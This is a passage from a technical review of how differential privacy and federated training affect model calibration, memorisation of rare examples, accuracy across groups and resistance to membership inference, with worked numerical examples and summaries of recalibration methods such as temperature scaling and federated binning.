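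A flatter distribution can still be well calibrated, since a less accurate model should be less confident. Ramesh and colleagues did not measure the ECE of their fine-tuned models. On the science articles, the private model at $\varepsilon = 16$ often scored better than the ordinary one on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, even though it wrote fewer true statements.

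Part of the contrast with Zhang and colleagues' classifiers may come from what is clipped. In GPT-J's training, the guarantee covered a passage of 512 tokens, and clipping shrank the whole passage's gradient by one factor, so it reduced the contribution of surprising tokens no more than that of the predictable ones beside them. In a classifier, each example has a single label, so clipping shrinks the gradients from surprising labels most. The two experiments also differ in the measure, the data and the amount of training, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

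### When the noise overwhelms the signal

With enough noise, a model learns almost nothing and its accuracy approaches chance. Ramesh and colleagues studied this regime by training GPT-2, a small text generator, on invented facts such as the capital of a fictional country. Some facts appeared once in each pass through the data, and others up to 60 times. They trained for 15 passes with a clipping bound of 1 and varied only the noise multiplier. They measured true-label confidence, the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

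Without noise, the pretrained model learned even facts that appeared only once per pass. At a noise multiplier of 0.5 ($\varepsilon = 30$), it learned only facts that appeared at least 60 times per pass. At 0.7 and above ($\varepsilon$ of 13 or less), it learned none of the facts, even after 900 total repetitions. Every run used clipping, so the noise must have caused this failure. A GPT-2 model trained from random weights needed even more repetitions.

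These results show that confidence in the true label drops sharply under heavy noise. The model may have become unsure or confidently wrong, since either would give the right answer a low probability. To see how different these cases can be, suppose a classifier with two equally common labels has learned nothing, so its logit for each input is pure noise and its accuracy is 50%.

| Standard deviation of the logit | Average top-label confidence | Accuracy |
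|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 50% |

All three models are only as accurate as random guessing, but the first is almost perfectly calibrated and the last is overconfident by 40 points. The difference comes from how much noise has accumulated in the outputs by the end of training, which depends on the step size, the number of steps and the size of the network as well as on $\varepsilon$.

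Zhang and colleagues tested their private MNLI model on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words. Its accuracy was 52.0%, about chance level, and its ECE was 0.479, almost the highest value possible at that accuracy, so the model must have been nearly certain of every answer. The ordinary model had 66.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.269. The private model's accuracy fell because of the change of data, not the noise, and its confidence stayed high. An engineer therefore cannot count on low confidence as a warning that a private model has failed.

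### What federation does without privacy

Federated training can harm calibration even without clipping or added noise. *Unlocking the Potential of Model Calibration in Federated Learning* (Chu, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared central training with federated averaging among 50 clients with different mixes of labels, both without privacy protection.

| Data | Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
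| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | Central | 68.3% | 0.058 |
| CIFAR-100 | Federated | 61.3% | 0.105 |
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | Central | 94.3% | 0.031 |
| FEMNIST | Federated | 91.0% | 0.042 |

On CIFAR-100 the expected calibration error (ECE) nearly doubled, and the federated models were overconfident. Four other federated algorithms, all designed to handle differences between clients, had ECEs between 0.094 and 0.125 on the same task, so better ways of combining the updates did not solve the problem.

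Chu and colleagues think the likely cause is differences between the clients' data. A client whose data has only a few of the labels can learn to make very confident predictions that fit its own data but may not hold for other clients' data. The paper's comparison does not isolate this cause, because the federated models were also less accurate. They were also trained differently. On CIFAR-100, each client went through its own data 500 times, while the central model went through its data 100 times. Longer training on less data is itself a common cause of overconfidence.

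*Distribution-Level AirComp for Wireless Federated Learning under Data Scarcity and Heterogeneity* (2025) also reports that standard federated methods gave overconfident predictions when clients had little data and the data differed between clients. In this setting, clients send their updates over a shared radio channel.

### How far the central findings carry over

The experiments that measured confidence under differential privacy used centralized data, and the federated experiments did not use differential privacy. Whether the effects of privacy and federated training on confidence combine additively depends on what is clipped.

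If each client, such as a hospital, runs DP-SGD on its own records, clipping limits each record's gradient and can reduce the influence of examples that contradict the model's predictions, as it does in central training. One would therefore expect the model to be overconfident, although each client has fewer records over which to spread the noise.

Under client-level privacy, each client instead clips its whole update once. In the example where 80% of inputs have label 1, suppose 100 clients each take one step per round and clip the resulting update at the equivalent of 0.1. If every client's data has the same 80:20 mix, each client's pushes cancel at $p = 0.80$ before clipping, so the confidence stays at 0.80. If the same data is split so that 80 clients hold only label 1 and 20 hold only label 0, each client behaves like a single record in the first illustration, and the confidence rises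 to 0.975. Client-level clipping should therefore affect confidence little when clients have similar data and much more when their data differ, which is also when federated training seems to produce overconfidence even without privacy.

This prediction comes from a model with one parameter, and there is little evidence to check it against. Maddock and colleagues describe calibration under both privacy and federation as mostly unexplored. Their experiments do not measure how private federated training changes confidence, because they trained the models without privacy and applied it only to the later step that corrects confidence.

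## Which examples lose the most confidence and accuracy?

Private training does the most harm to unusual examples, such as records from a small group or odd variants of a common class. In the earlier illustration with identical inputs, clipping at 0.1 raised the probability of the majority label from 0.80 to 0.975, so true-label confidence on the minority records fell from 0.20 to 0.025. This loss isn't visible in the average over all records, which rose from 0.68 to 0.785. Noise adds to the harm because a rare pattern has few examples to outweigh the noise.

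### How many examples a pattern needs

Suppose $k$ training examples share a rare pattern, and learning it means moving the weights in one particular direction. Each example enters a step of DP-SGD with probability $q$, and when it does, its clipped gradient pushes in that direction with length $C$. Over $T$ steps, the $k$ examples push with a total strength of about $kqTC$. The noise along the same direction accumulates, as before, to a standard deviation of $\sigma C\sqrt T$. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

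$$\frac{kqTC}{\sigma C\sqrt T} = \frac{k\,q\sqrt T}{\sigma}$$

With $q = 0.01$, $T = 10{,}000$ and $\sigma = 1$, the ratio is $k$. The signal from one unusual example is about as large as one standard deviation of the noise, so it is hard to distinguish from the noise, while the combined signal from fifty similar examples is easy to distinguish. The table also gives the ratio for $\sigma = 4$ and the probability that the noise outweighs the signal and moves the model in the wrong direction.

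| Examples sharing the pattern | Ratio at σ = 1 (ε roughly 6) | Chance of a wrong move | Ratio at σ = 4 (ε about 1.3) | Chance of a wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 0.25 | 40% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.75 | 23% |
| 10 | 10 | Almost none | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 50 | Almost none | 12.5 | Almost none |

When $\sigma$ is well above 1, $q\sqrt T/\sigma$ is also the usual approximation for $\mu$, the privacy-loss measure in Gaussian differential privacy, so the ratio is about $k\mu$. Because $\mu$ limits what an attacker can learn about one record, a guarantee strong enough to hide that record also keeps the model from learning any pattern found only in it.

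The ratio describes a favourable case in which every gradient is at least as long as $C$ throughout training, all $k$ gradients point the same way, this direction never changes, and no other example pushes along it. If only 0.3 of each clipped gradient lies along the shared direction, fifty examples count as fifteen. Opposition from common examples matters even more. Suppose 500 rare examples push one way at the clipping bound of 1, and 6,000 common ones push the other way with a strength of 0.1 each. The rare examples' total push is 500, against 600 from the common ones. If the rare examples' unclipped gradients had length 5, their total without clipping would have been 2,500. A high ratio means that the push stands out from the noise, but the model may still not move far enough to change its predictions.

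### Why rare cases need memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a theoretical reason why this limit should reduce accuracy. An algorithm memorises a training example's label if the models it trains usually predict that label correctly when the example is in their training data and usually get it wrong when it is not. The memorisation score is the probability of a correct prediction with the example in the training data minus the probability without it. If models identify a strange photograph of a bus 90% of the time when they trained on it and 20% of the time when they did not, its score is 0.7.

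Feldman starts by observing that real data has a long tail. A class such as "bird" consists of many subpopulations (species, poses, lighting conditions), and most of them are rare. In a dataset of $n$ examples, many subpopulations appear only once. Some of these single examples come from subpopulations with a frequency of around $1/n$, which are likely to appear again in new data, so memorising their labels improves accuracy. Others are outliers that will never recur. An algorithm can't tell the two apart from one sample, so it has to memorise both to benefit from the useful ones.

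Not fitting rare examples can increase error substantially. Feldman analyzed a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. An algorithm that does not fit them has an error about 7 points above the best achievable error, which is about 15% with ten classes.

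Differential privacy limits memorisation because adding one example can change the probability of any prediction only slightly. If ten labels are equally likely for an example the model has not seen, Feldman bounds the chance that the model gets it right after training by $e^{\varepsilon}/10 + \delta$. This bound is 60% at $\varepsilon \approx 1.8$ and passes 100% at $\varepsilon \approx 2.3$, so it gives no limit at $\varepsilon = 8$, which many experiments use. The same reasoning with $\mu$ gives a tighter bound. The chance can rise from 10% to at most 39% at $\mu = 1$ ($\varepsilon \approx 4.4$) and 76% at $\mu = 2$ ($\varepsilon \approx 10$). With three examples from the same subpopulation, the bound at $\mu = 1$ is 96%, in line with the table above. The chance in a real training run may be far below these bounds.

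Feldman also calculated how the loss of accuracy differs between groups, assuming ten classes and a memorisation score of at most 0.5, which corresponds to $\varepsilon \approx 1.8$.

| Subpopulations in the group | Training examples | Lowest achievable error | Extra error from limited memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

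If the groups in the first two rows train one model together, the noise harms the smaller group more than twice as much as the larger one, although both have the same privacy guarantee. The third row shows that the noise does more harm to a group with plenty of data if its data is more varied.

Mislabelled records and correct but unusual ones both contradict the rest of the data and produce long gradients. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of rarity: small classes, atypical members of a class, and errors. They argue that privacy mechanisms that keep a model from memorising errors also discard the atypical examples it needs to treat small groups fairly.

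### Testing the argument on real images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested whether memorised examples help on new data. They trained 4,000 models on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the images, because retraining a model without each example in turn would have taken millions of runs. They then compared the models trained on a given image with those trained without it. They used the same comparison to find pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points.

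Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 such pairs, which involved 888 of the 10,000 test images. Of these test images, 774 were paired with only one training image. When they removed the training images in the pairs, at most 2% of the training set, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the drop came from the 888 test images, on which accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. The removed images had helped the model classify test images that closely resembled them and almost nothing else, as the long-tail argument predicts.

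On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of images at random. Memorisation mattered little on MNIST because its digits are so alike. In CIFAR-100, some of the most strongly linked training and test images were near-duplicates, so part of the benefit of memorisation comes from how its makers collected the images. None of these models were trained with differential privacy, so the experiments measure how much memorisation adds to accuracy. A private model would lose only the part of that gain that its privacy guarantee prevents.

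### A theory of DP-SGD on long-tailed data

Feldman's bounds hold for any private algorithm and don't describe how training proceeds. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses DP-SGD step by step in a two-layer neural network. In its data model, every example contains a signal $u_k$ shared by all members of class $k$ and an individual pattern drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the class through a matrix $A_k$. The network can classify an example by its shared signal or by its resemblance to individual patterns it has memorised.

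Clipping enters through a factor for each class,

$$\Lambda_k = \frac{C}{\lVert u_k\rVert + \lVert A_k\rVert_F}$$

where the denominator is the typical size of an example in the class. If the signal has size 1 and $C$ is 1, a class whose individual patterns have size 3 gets a factor of 0.25, and one with patterns of size 9 gets 0.1. Varied classes therefore learn more slowly. Memorisation builds up in proportion to this factor, and the privacy noise works against it.

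Only part of the training loss vanishes with more steps. The bound on the remaining part is proportional to the noise and inversely proportional to $\Lambda_k$ and to the number of examples in the class, so halving the size of a class doubles the bound.

For test data, the theory gives one bound for networks that rely on the shared signal and another for networks that rely on memorised patterns. Both bounds subtract the privacy noise, times a multiplier, from the useful signal. The multiplier is $\sqrt{2\ln(2/p)}$ for the shared signal, where $p$ is the small probability that the bound fails, and at least $\sqrt d$ for memorised patterns, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. With $p = 0.05$ and $d = 1{,}000$, the multipliers are about 2.7 and 32, so if both sources of information are equally strong, the noise does about twelve times as much damage to the memorised one. In ordinary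 training, more atypical examples can reduce the error because their patterns are more distinctive. Above a certain noise level, the bound no longer includes this benefit.

These results compare upper bounds on the error, and a larger upper bound does not prove a larger error. The proofs also require the batch size to be a fixed fraction of the dataset, and they define an example as long-tailed by how well it matches the weights of a model trained without privacy.

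The experiments, all at $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, support the main prediction. Zhang, Xie and colleagues first generated artificial data with five classes, 1,000 dimensions and 100 training examples per class, and varied how strong the shared signal was and how distinctive the individual patterns were. Without privacy, the network classified well even with almost no shared signal, as long as the patterns were distinctive. With privacy, it came close to the best accuracy when the signal was strong and did badly when the signal was weak, however distinctive the patterns were. Privacy also reduced the network's alignment with the memorised patterns from about the same as its alignment with the signal to far below it, and sometimes to negative values.

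They then trained small image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ranked the test images by how much each one added to the variation within its class. Accuracy was nearly the same across the ranking without differential privacy, but with it, accuracy was much lower for the images that added the most variation. An image can rank high because it is a valid rare variant or because it is badly drawn, and this test does not separate the two.

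### Unequal losses between groups

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) measured the effect directly in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. In their most controlled experiment, they cut the number of 8s in the MNIST training data from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone. A model trained without differential privacy still recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. A model trained with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 6.2$ recognised 98% of 2s but only 77% of 8s.

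They also tested clipping and noise separately. With either one alone, accuracy on the 8s was 93%, so most of the drop came from combining them, the same interference that Watson and colleagues found in the overall loss. The gradient lengths suggest why. With both clipping and noise, the average gradient for the 8s started at a length of 170 and was still 110 after 60 epochs, well above the clipping bound of 1. The model was still far from learning the class, but clipping prevented the large steps it needed, and the noise was about as large as the clipped gradients.

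This experiment also tests the simple ratio. With a batch size of 256, about 54,600 training images, 60 epochs and $\sigma = 0.8$, the ratio per example is about 0.66, so 500 examples should produce a signal about 330 standard deviations above the noise. But the model lost 20 points on them. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left only 50 images of the digit, a ratio of about 33, the model could not learn the class at all with $\varepsilon$ below 10. The assumptions behind the ratio fail here because people write 8s in many ways, so their gradients differ, and because thousands of 3s and 9s produce opposing gradients on shared features. The ratio gives only the smallest number of examples that could be enough, and the real number can be many times larger.

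The pattern held in other datasets. When a gender classifier was trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, private training reduced its accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. In a test with 72 subgroups by age, gender and skin colour, the subgroups on which the ordinary model did worst tended to lose the most accuracy. Group size did not fully explain the losses, though. In a set of plant and animal photographs, reptiles were relatively rare, but both the private and the ordinary model recognised them well.

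The usual remedies for imbalance are hard to combine with DP-SGD. Counting each rare example ten times lets one example shift the sum by $10C$, so the same guarantee needs ten times the noise. Larger batches narrowed the gap between the digits but used more of the privacy budget. Feldman suggests giving small groups a weaker guarantee, which would improve their accuracy but protect their privacy less.

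### Clients with unusual data

Under client-level privacy, $k$ counts clients, not records, so someone who has typed a thousand messages in a rare dialect still counts as one. With a million clients, 1,000 expected per round, 10,000 rounds and $\sigma = 1$, the ratio is $0.1k$. The combined contribution of ten such people therefore only equals one standard deviation of the noise, and it takes hundreds of them to stand out clearly.

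A small group of organisations is worse off. If five hospitals all take part in 100 rounds with $\sigma = 10$, which gives $\mu = 1$, the ratio is again $k$. A form of a disease that only one hospital treats has a ratio of 1 however many patients have it, and even a pattern common to all five hospitals has a ratio of only 5. Sample-level privacy helps such a hospital, because fifty patients then count as fifty. But if every hospital adds the full noise itself, the total noise is $\sqrt 5$ times as large, and fifty patients count as about 22.

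Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also trained a model to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users, with 100 users per round, and compared its accuracy across users with different vocabulary sizes. The private model was less accurate than the ordinary one for users with 500 to 1,000 different words, about as accurate for users with larger vocabularies, and much more accurate for users with very small ones. Users with very small vocabularies mostly posted emojis and symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single placeholder that is trivial to predict. The private model favored the most popular words and used fewer different ones.

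The results fit the idea that private training favours what clients have in common, but users with the largest vocabularies lost little, so unusual clients do not always lose out. The settings imply a noise multiplier of about 0.01, far too low for a useful privacy guarantee, so the differences between users probably come mainly from clipping. Overall accuracy was about 18% for both models, and a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed the differences between clients.

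### The protection this buys

The loss on rare examples follows from an intended effect of differential privacy, which is to limit how much any one record influences the model. Membership inference attacks, which test whether a record was in the training data, work because a model's confidence in the true label is higher for training examples than for new ones. The gap is widest for memorised examples, where confidence depends most on whether the example was in the training data.

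Attackers can measure the gap as confidence $p$, as loss $-\log p$ or as log-odds $\log(p/(1-p))$. Brännvall (2026) points out in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* that these carry the same information, since each rises or falls steadily with the others. The leading attack, LiRA, uses log-odds. The attacker trains many imitation models, some with the record and some without, and checks which set the real model resembles. Suppose models trained without a patient's record give its true label an average confidence of 0.60 (log-odds 0.4), and models trained with it give 0.95 (log-odds 2.9), with a log-odds spread of 1 in both cases. If the real model gives 0.90 (log-odds 2.2), that value is about 3.8 times as likely to come from a model trained with the record as from one trained without it.

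*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) reports the clearest recent federated results. De Carvalho Bertoli took part in an attack exercise that NIST organised in 2025. Four clients held genetic records of soybean plants, and each trained a model to predict seed coat colour. The attacker could query the clients' models and knew which records one of the clients held. The attacker had to assign 73 other records to the right client or to none. A separate test measured what share of one client's 13 training records the attack could find while wrongly flagging at most 1% of the other records.

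| | No privacy | ε = 200 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records assigned correctly (guessing gives about 26%) | 53.4% | 38.4% | 24.7% |
| Training records found, combined attack | 46.2% | 30.8% | 0% |
| Training records found, simplified LiRA | 92.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy of a federated model after 50 rounds | About 93% | 80–85% | 16–47% |

Privacy noise closed the gap that the attacks rely on, but at $\varepsilon = 10$ the model also learned almost nothing, so it had almost nothing to leak. Guessing among the four equally likely colours would be 25% accurate. The setting is extreme, with 125,767 genetic features per record and fewer than 100 relevant records per client available to the attacker. The test included only 13 training records, so each one changes the rate by 7.7 points. The private models also used a different optimiser and type of normalisation, so noise and clipping may not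 account for the whole change. De Carvalho Bertoli attributes the attack's failure to flatter confidence scores, but inferred this from the attack results without measuring the confidence gap.

Kuehne-Schlinkert (2026), in *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning*, reports a similar trade-off for central training on Texas100, a set of hospital records. Attack success was measured by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set, where 0.5 is guessing. Without differential privacy, the AUC was 0.79 and the model's accuracy was 53%. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the AUC was 0.55 and accuracy was 42%, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ they were 0.52 and 21%. Most of the protection against this attack was therefore achieved at $\varepsilon = 8$, with an 11-point loss of accuracy. Lowering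 $\varepsilon$ to 1 reduced accuracy by another 21 points and added very little protection.

Other tests also show that moderate budgets stop the standard attacks. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) reports an AUC close to 0.5 for four attacks on several private training methods, at every $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 8. These averages are weak evidence about unusual records, which are the easiest to recognise. The formal guarantee is more informative for those records. At $\mu = 2$, or $\varepsilon$ of about 10, no attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can identify a given training record more than 37% of the time, and at $\mu = 1$ the limit is 9%.

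Without differential privacy, the risk of membership inference depends on how closely the model has fitted its training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the ratio of test loss to training loss tracks LiRA's success, so developers can use the ratio to monitor leakage without running an attack. The paper also found LiRA less effective under realistic conditions than earlier work had suggested.

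In a federated system, attackers may see the model after every round. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *United We Defend*, found that the gap between the average loss on training records and on other records widened markedly after about 60 rounds. They also tested what happens when only some clients defend themselves. A defence made a client's records hard to tell from records outside the system, but easier to tell from the records of undefended clients, which the shared model had fitted more closely. A hospital that adds noise while its partners do not may therefore stand out because the model has low confidence on its records, although differential privacy still limits what anyone can learn about each record.

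## Can confidence be corrected without weakening privacy?

Engineers can correct much of a private model's overconfidence after training, with little loss of accuracy and under the same privacy guarantee. They hold back some of the private data, use it to learn a small adjustment to the model's probabilities, and add noise to that step too. This works well in central training, but there is less evidence from federated training, where the improvements are often tiny.

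### Three ways to adjust a finished model

Recalibration leaves the model's weights alone and changes how its scores become probabilities. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every logit $z_k$ by one number $T$, the temperature, before turning the logits into probabilities:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 spreads the probability more evenly over the labels, and one below 1 concentrates it. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on data the model did not train on.

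In the earlier illustration, clipping left a model 97.5% confident in a label that was right 80% of the time. Its logit was 3.66. Suppose engineers hold back 100 records, of which 80 carry that label. The loss on these records is lowest at a probability of 0.80, which is a logit of 1.39, so the best temperature is 3.66/1.39, or about 2.64. Dividing the logit by this temperature lowers the confidence to 80% and the average loss from 0.76 to 0.50. The model still predicts the same label for every input, so its accuracy stays at 80%.

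Platt scaling learns a multiplier and an offset, replacing the logit $z$ with $az + b$. With $c$ labels, it can learn a full matrix and a list of offsets, $c^2 + c$ numbers in total. Histogram binning uses observed accuracy instead of a formula. If the model gave 50 held-back examples a confidence between 0.9 and 1 and got 38 of them right, binning replaces every future score in that range with 0.76.

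Simple adjustments tend to work best when the held-back set is small. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, temperature scaling with 5,000 held-back images cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013, and binning cut it to 0.027. The matrix version of Platt scaling raised it to 0.255 because it had to fit 10,100 parameters to the same images.

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison to date of methods for correcting confidence. It covers dozens of methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset, none involving private training. Smooth adjustments such as scaling generally beat binning. Binning often scored well on ECE but made the probabilities worse overall, because giving every example in a bin the same score erases the differences between them. The best method for tasks with many labels had as many parameters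 as matrix scaling but penalised large adjustments.

### Keeping the same guarantee

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that the privacy guarantee for the training data does not cover held-back data. A temperature depends on the records used to fit it, so the fitting must also be private. Engineers can fit it with DP-SGD, clipping each held-back example's gradient and adding noise.

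The privacy budgets of two computations on the same records normally add up, so training and recalibrating at $\varepsilon = 8$ each could bring the total to 16. Zhang and colleagues, who measured the overconfidence of private classifiers, avoid this by splitting the records at random, training on 90% and recalibrating on the other 10%.

Suppose Alice's record is in the training part. It can then affect the model only within the limits of $(\varepsilon, \delta)$, and recalibration reveals nothing more about her because it uses only the finished model and other people's records. If her record is in the held-back part, it can affect only the temperature, again within $(\varepsilon, \delta)$. Either way, her record enters only one private computation, so the whole procedure has the same privacy guarantee as a single stage. This requires a split that does not depend on the data, so engineers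 could not, for example, hold back the records that look hardest.

Under client-level privacy, training and recalibration have to use different clients. If every client sets aside a tenth of its own records for recalibration, it takes part in both stages and the two privacy budgets combine. The total can still be only slightly larger than the training budget. Under Gaussian differential privacy, for example, training at $\mu = 1$ and recalibrating at $\mu = 0.3$ gives a total $\mu$ of $\sqrt{1 + 0.09}$, or about 1.04.

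### Results in central training

Zhang and colleagues recalibrated their seven private classifiers with sample-level privacy at $\varepsilon = 8$. The table gives the ECE on test data.

| Task | Private model | After private temperature scaling | After private Platt scaling | Ordinary model, not recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.090 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.079 |
| SUN397 | 0.130 | 0.076 | 0.104 | 0.106 |
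| Food101 | 0.154 | 0.054 | 0.055 | 0.035 |
| MNLI | 0.166 | 0.085 | 0.049 | 0.070 |
| QNLI | 0.149 | 0.092 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| QQP | 0.130 | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.089 |
| SST-2 | 0.105 | 0.067 | 0.020 | 0.043 |

Zhang and colleagues report that recalibration reduced ECE 3.1-fold on average. The average reduction was about 2.3-fold for temperature scaling and 3.9-fold for Platt scaling, which did much better on three of the four text tasks. Some recalibrated private models were better calibrated than the ordinary models, but this comparison favors the private models because the ordinary models were not recalibrated.

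Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.0 points. Temperature scaling cannot change which class a model predicts, so with this method the drop comes from training on 10% less data.

The noise in the recalibration step did almost no harm. At $\varepsilon = 8$, temperatures fitted with and without noise gave the same ECE to within 0.0001. The norm of the noise is a thousand times smaller for one parameter than for a million. Fitting the temperature on a tenth of the data makes its noise ten times larger, but at the same clipping bound that is still a hundred times smaller than the noise on a million parameters.

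Platt scaling loses this advantage when there are many labels. On SUN397 at $\varepsilon = 3$, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.281 to 0.018, while Platt scaling left it at 0.283. Platt scaling's full matrix has about 158,000 entries for 397 labels, so noise and too little held-out data probably both contributed to the failure.

A temperature also works well only on data similar to the data it was learned from. Recalibrating the private MNLI model on MNLI only lowered its ECE on HANS, the set of misleading sentence pairs, from 0.479 to 0.354.

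### Recalibrating across clients

Maddock and colleagues applied recalibration to federated training with client-level privacy. They tested it on seven datasets. They split five of these among 100 clients so that most clients had many examples of only a few labels. The other two came already divided, one by the writer of each handwriting sample (1,778 people) and the other by speaking role in Shakespeare (607 roles). Each client set aside 10% of its data for recalibration. The server added the noise after secure aggregation.

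Their first algorithm, FedBinning, builds histograms. For each label, a client sorts its held-back examples into bins by the probability the model gives that label, then counts how many examples in each bin have the label and how many do not. The server adds up the counts, replaces each score with the share of examples in its bin that have the label, and rescales the new scores to add up to 1. The version they tested starts with 128 bins per label, merges neighbouring bins to make coarser histograms, and averages the results.

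Plain binning lowers accuracy when clients hold different labels. Suppose the model is usually right when it gives "cat" a probability of 0.85, but none of the clients sampled so far has any cats. Their counts for that bin then contain only a few dogs that the model mistook for cats. The server therefore replaces the 0.85 score with 0, and the model stops recognising the cats it had scored at 0.85. The loss of accuracy is worst when recalibration runs for only a few rounds, before the server has received counts from a mix of clients.

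Maddock and colleagues fixed this by averaging the new score with the model's original one. The weight on the new score is the fraction of that label's examples that the server has counted so far. If it has counted 10% of the cat examples, the score becomes $0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 0.85 = 0.765$, and "cat" probably remains the top label.

Maddock and colleagues' second algorithm, FedScaling, treats the adjustment as a small model and trains it by federated averaging. Each client fits a temperature, or a longer list of multipliers and offsets, and the server averages them. Offsets cause the same problem as plain binning, because a client with many dog examples learns offsets that push every prediction towards "dog". A temperature avoids this problem because it cannot change the predicted label. For the longer lists, they added a constraint that keeps the labels in their original order.

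The table gives classwise ECE, which can be at most 2 divided by the number of labels, or 20% for ten labels and 2% for a hundred, so the rows are not comparable. All results are for 12 rounds of recalibration, and the private ones have $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

| Dataset | No recalibration | Weighted binning, no noise | Temperature, no noise | Weighted binning, ε = 1 | Temperature, ε = 1 |
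|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.11% | 2.50% | 2.43% | 3.09% | 4.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.94% | 0.29% | 0.34% | 0.13%, but accuracy fell by over a point | 0.35% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.05% | 1.48% | 2.17% | 2.05% | 2.01% |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs) | 0.21% | 0.19% | 0.20% | 0.21% | 0.20% |
| FEMNIST | 0.18% | 0.15% | 0.18% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| MNIST | 0.77% | 0.59% | 0.76% | 0.77% | 0.75% |
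| Shakespeare (next character) | 0.14% | 0.20% | 0.17% | 0.15% | 0.14% |

Without noise, weighted binning beat temperature scaling on five of the seven datasets. Histograms can describe errors of any shape, and counts from many clients add up to nearly the histogram that central training would have produced. Binning needs time to accumulate these counts, and in a longer test on CIFAR-10, it overtook temperature scaling at about 30 rounds.

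When noise is added, the result depends on how many values each client releases. A client sends one temperature per round but two histograms per label. At the same clipping bound, each count needs $\sqrt{2c}$ times as much noise as a temperature does, which is 4.5 times for ten labels and 14 times for a hundred. The counts are also small. With evenly divided data, a CIFAR-10 client has about 70 held-back images to spread over 2,560 counts, and noise of standard deviation 20 would make a bin with six hits and four misses meaningless.

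Clipping also distorts the histograms. Maddock and colleagues used a bound of 10 for examples with a given label and 50 for those without it. If a client had 10 examples with the label and 90 without it, all in one bin, clipping would raise the apparent share with the label from 10% to 17%. At $\varepsilon = 1$, binning without the weights increased the classwise ECE on MNIST from 0.77% to 9.38%. The private form of the weights prevents this by comparing each label's count with the expected noise. When the noise dominates, the weight falls to nearly zero and the model keeps its original probabilities, which is why several private binning results match the column without recalibration.

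Maddock and colleagues recommend temperature scaling when privacy is required. Their results support this mainly because temperature scaling does no harm. It improved calibration substantially on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but hardly at all on the other five datasets. Weighted binning still did better on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling sometimes worked slightly better with privacy than without it, as on SVHN and MNIST, apparently because clipping stops a client with unusual labels from moving the shared temperature too far.

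These experiments recalibrated models trained without privacy, so they do not show whether recalibration corrects the overconfidence that private training causes, or what protecting both stages would require. Each client's data was used in both training and recalibration, so a fully private version would have to add the privacy budgets of the two stages or reserve some clients for recalibration. Reserving a tenth of 100 clients would leave only ten for recalibration, which would make each client's contribution harder to hide.

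### Changing the training instead

Engineers can also try to prevent the overconfidence with a different clipping rule. Bu and colleagues' global clipping discards every gradient longer than a threshold $Z$ and multiplies all the others by $C/Z$. No gradient ends up longer than $C$, so the same amount of noise gives the same privacy guarantee as in ordinary clipping. A simulated membership attack on CIFAR-10 did about as well against global clipping (AUC 0.648) as against ordinary clipping (0.644), compared with 0.717 without privacy.

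Global clipping weakens the signal relative to the noise. With the settings Bu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, $C = 1.5$ and $Z = 75$, ordinary clipping shortens a gradient of length 3 to 1.5, while global clipping shortens it to 0.06, and the noise is the same size in both cases. This may explain why their model lost four points of accuracy while its calibration improved.

The method improved calibration much less in the pretrained models of Zhang and colleagues. On Food101 it reduced the ECE from 0.154 to 0.102, about half the improvement from temperature scaling, and it lowered accuracy more. On SUN397 the ECE fell only from 0.130 to 0.113, while accuracy dropped by six points. On the four text tasks the ECE changed by less than 0.001.

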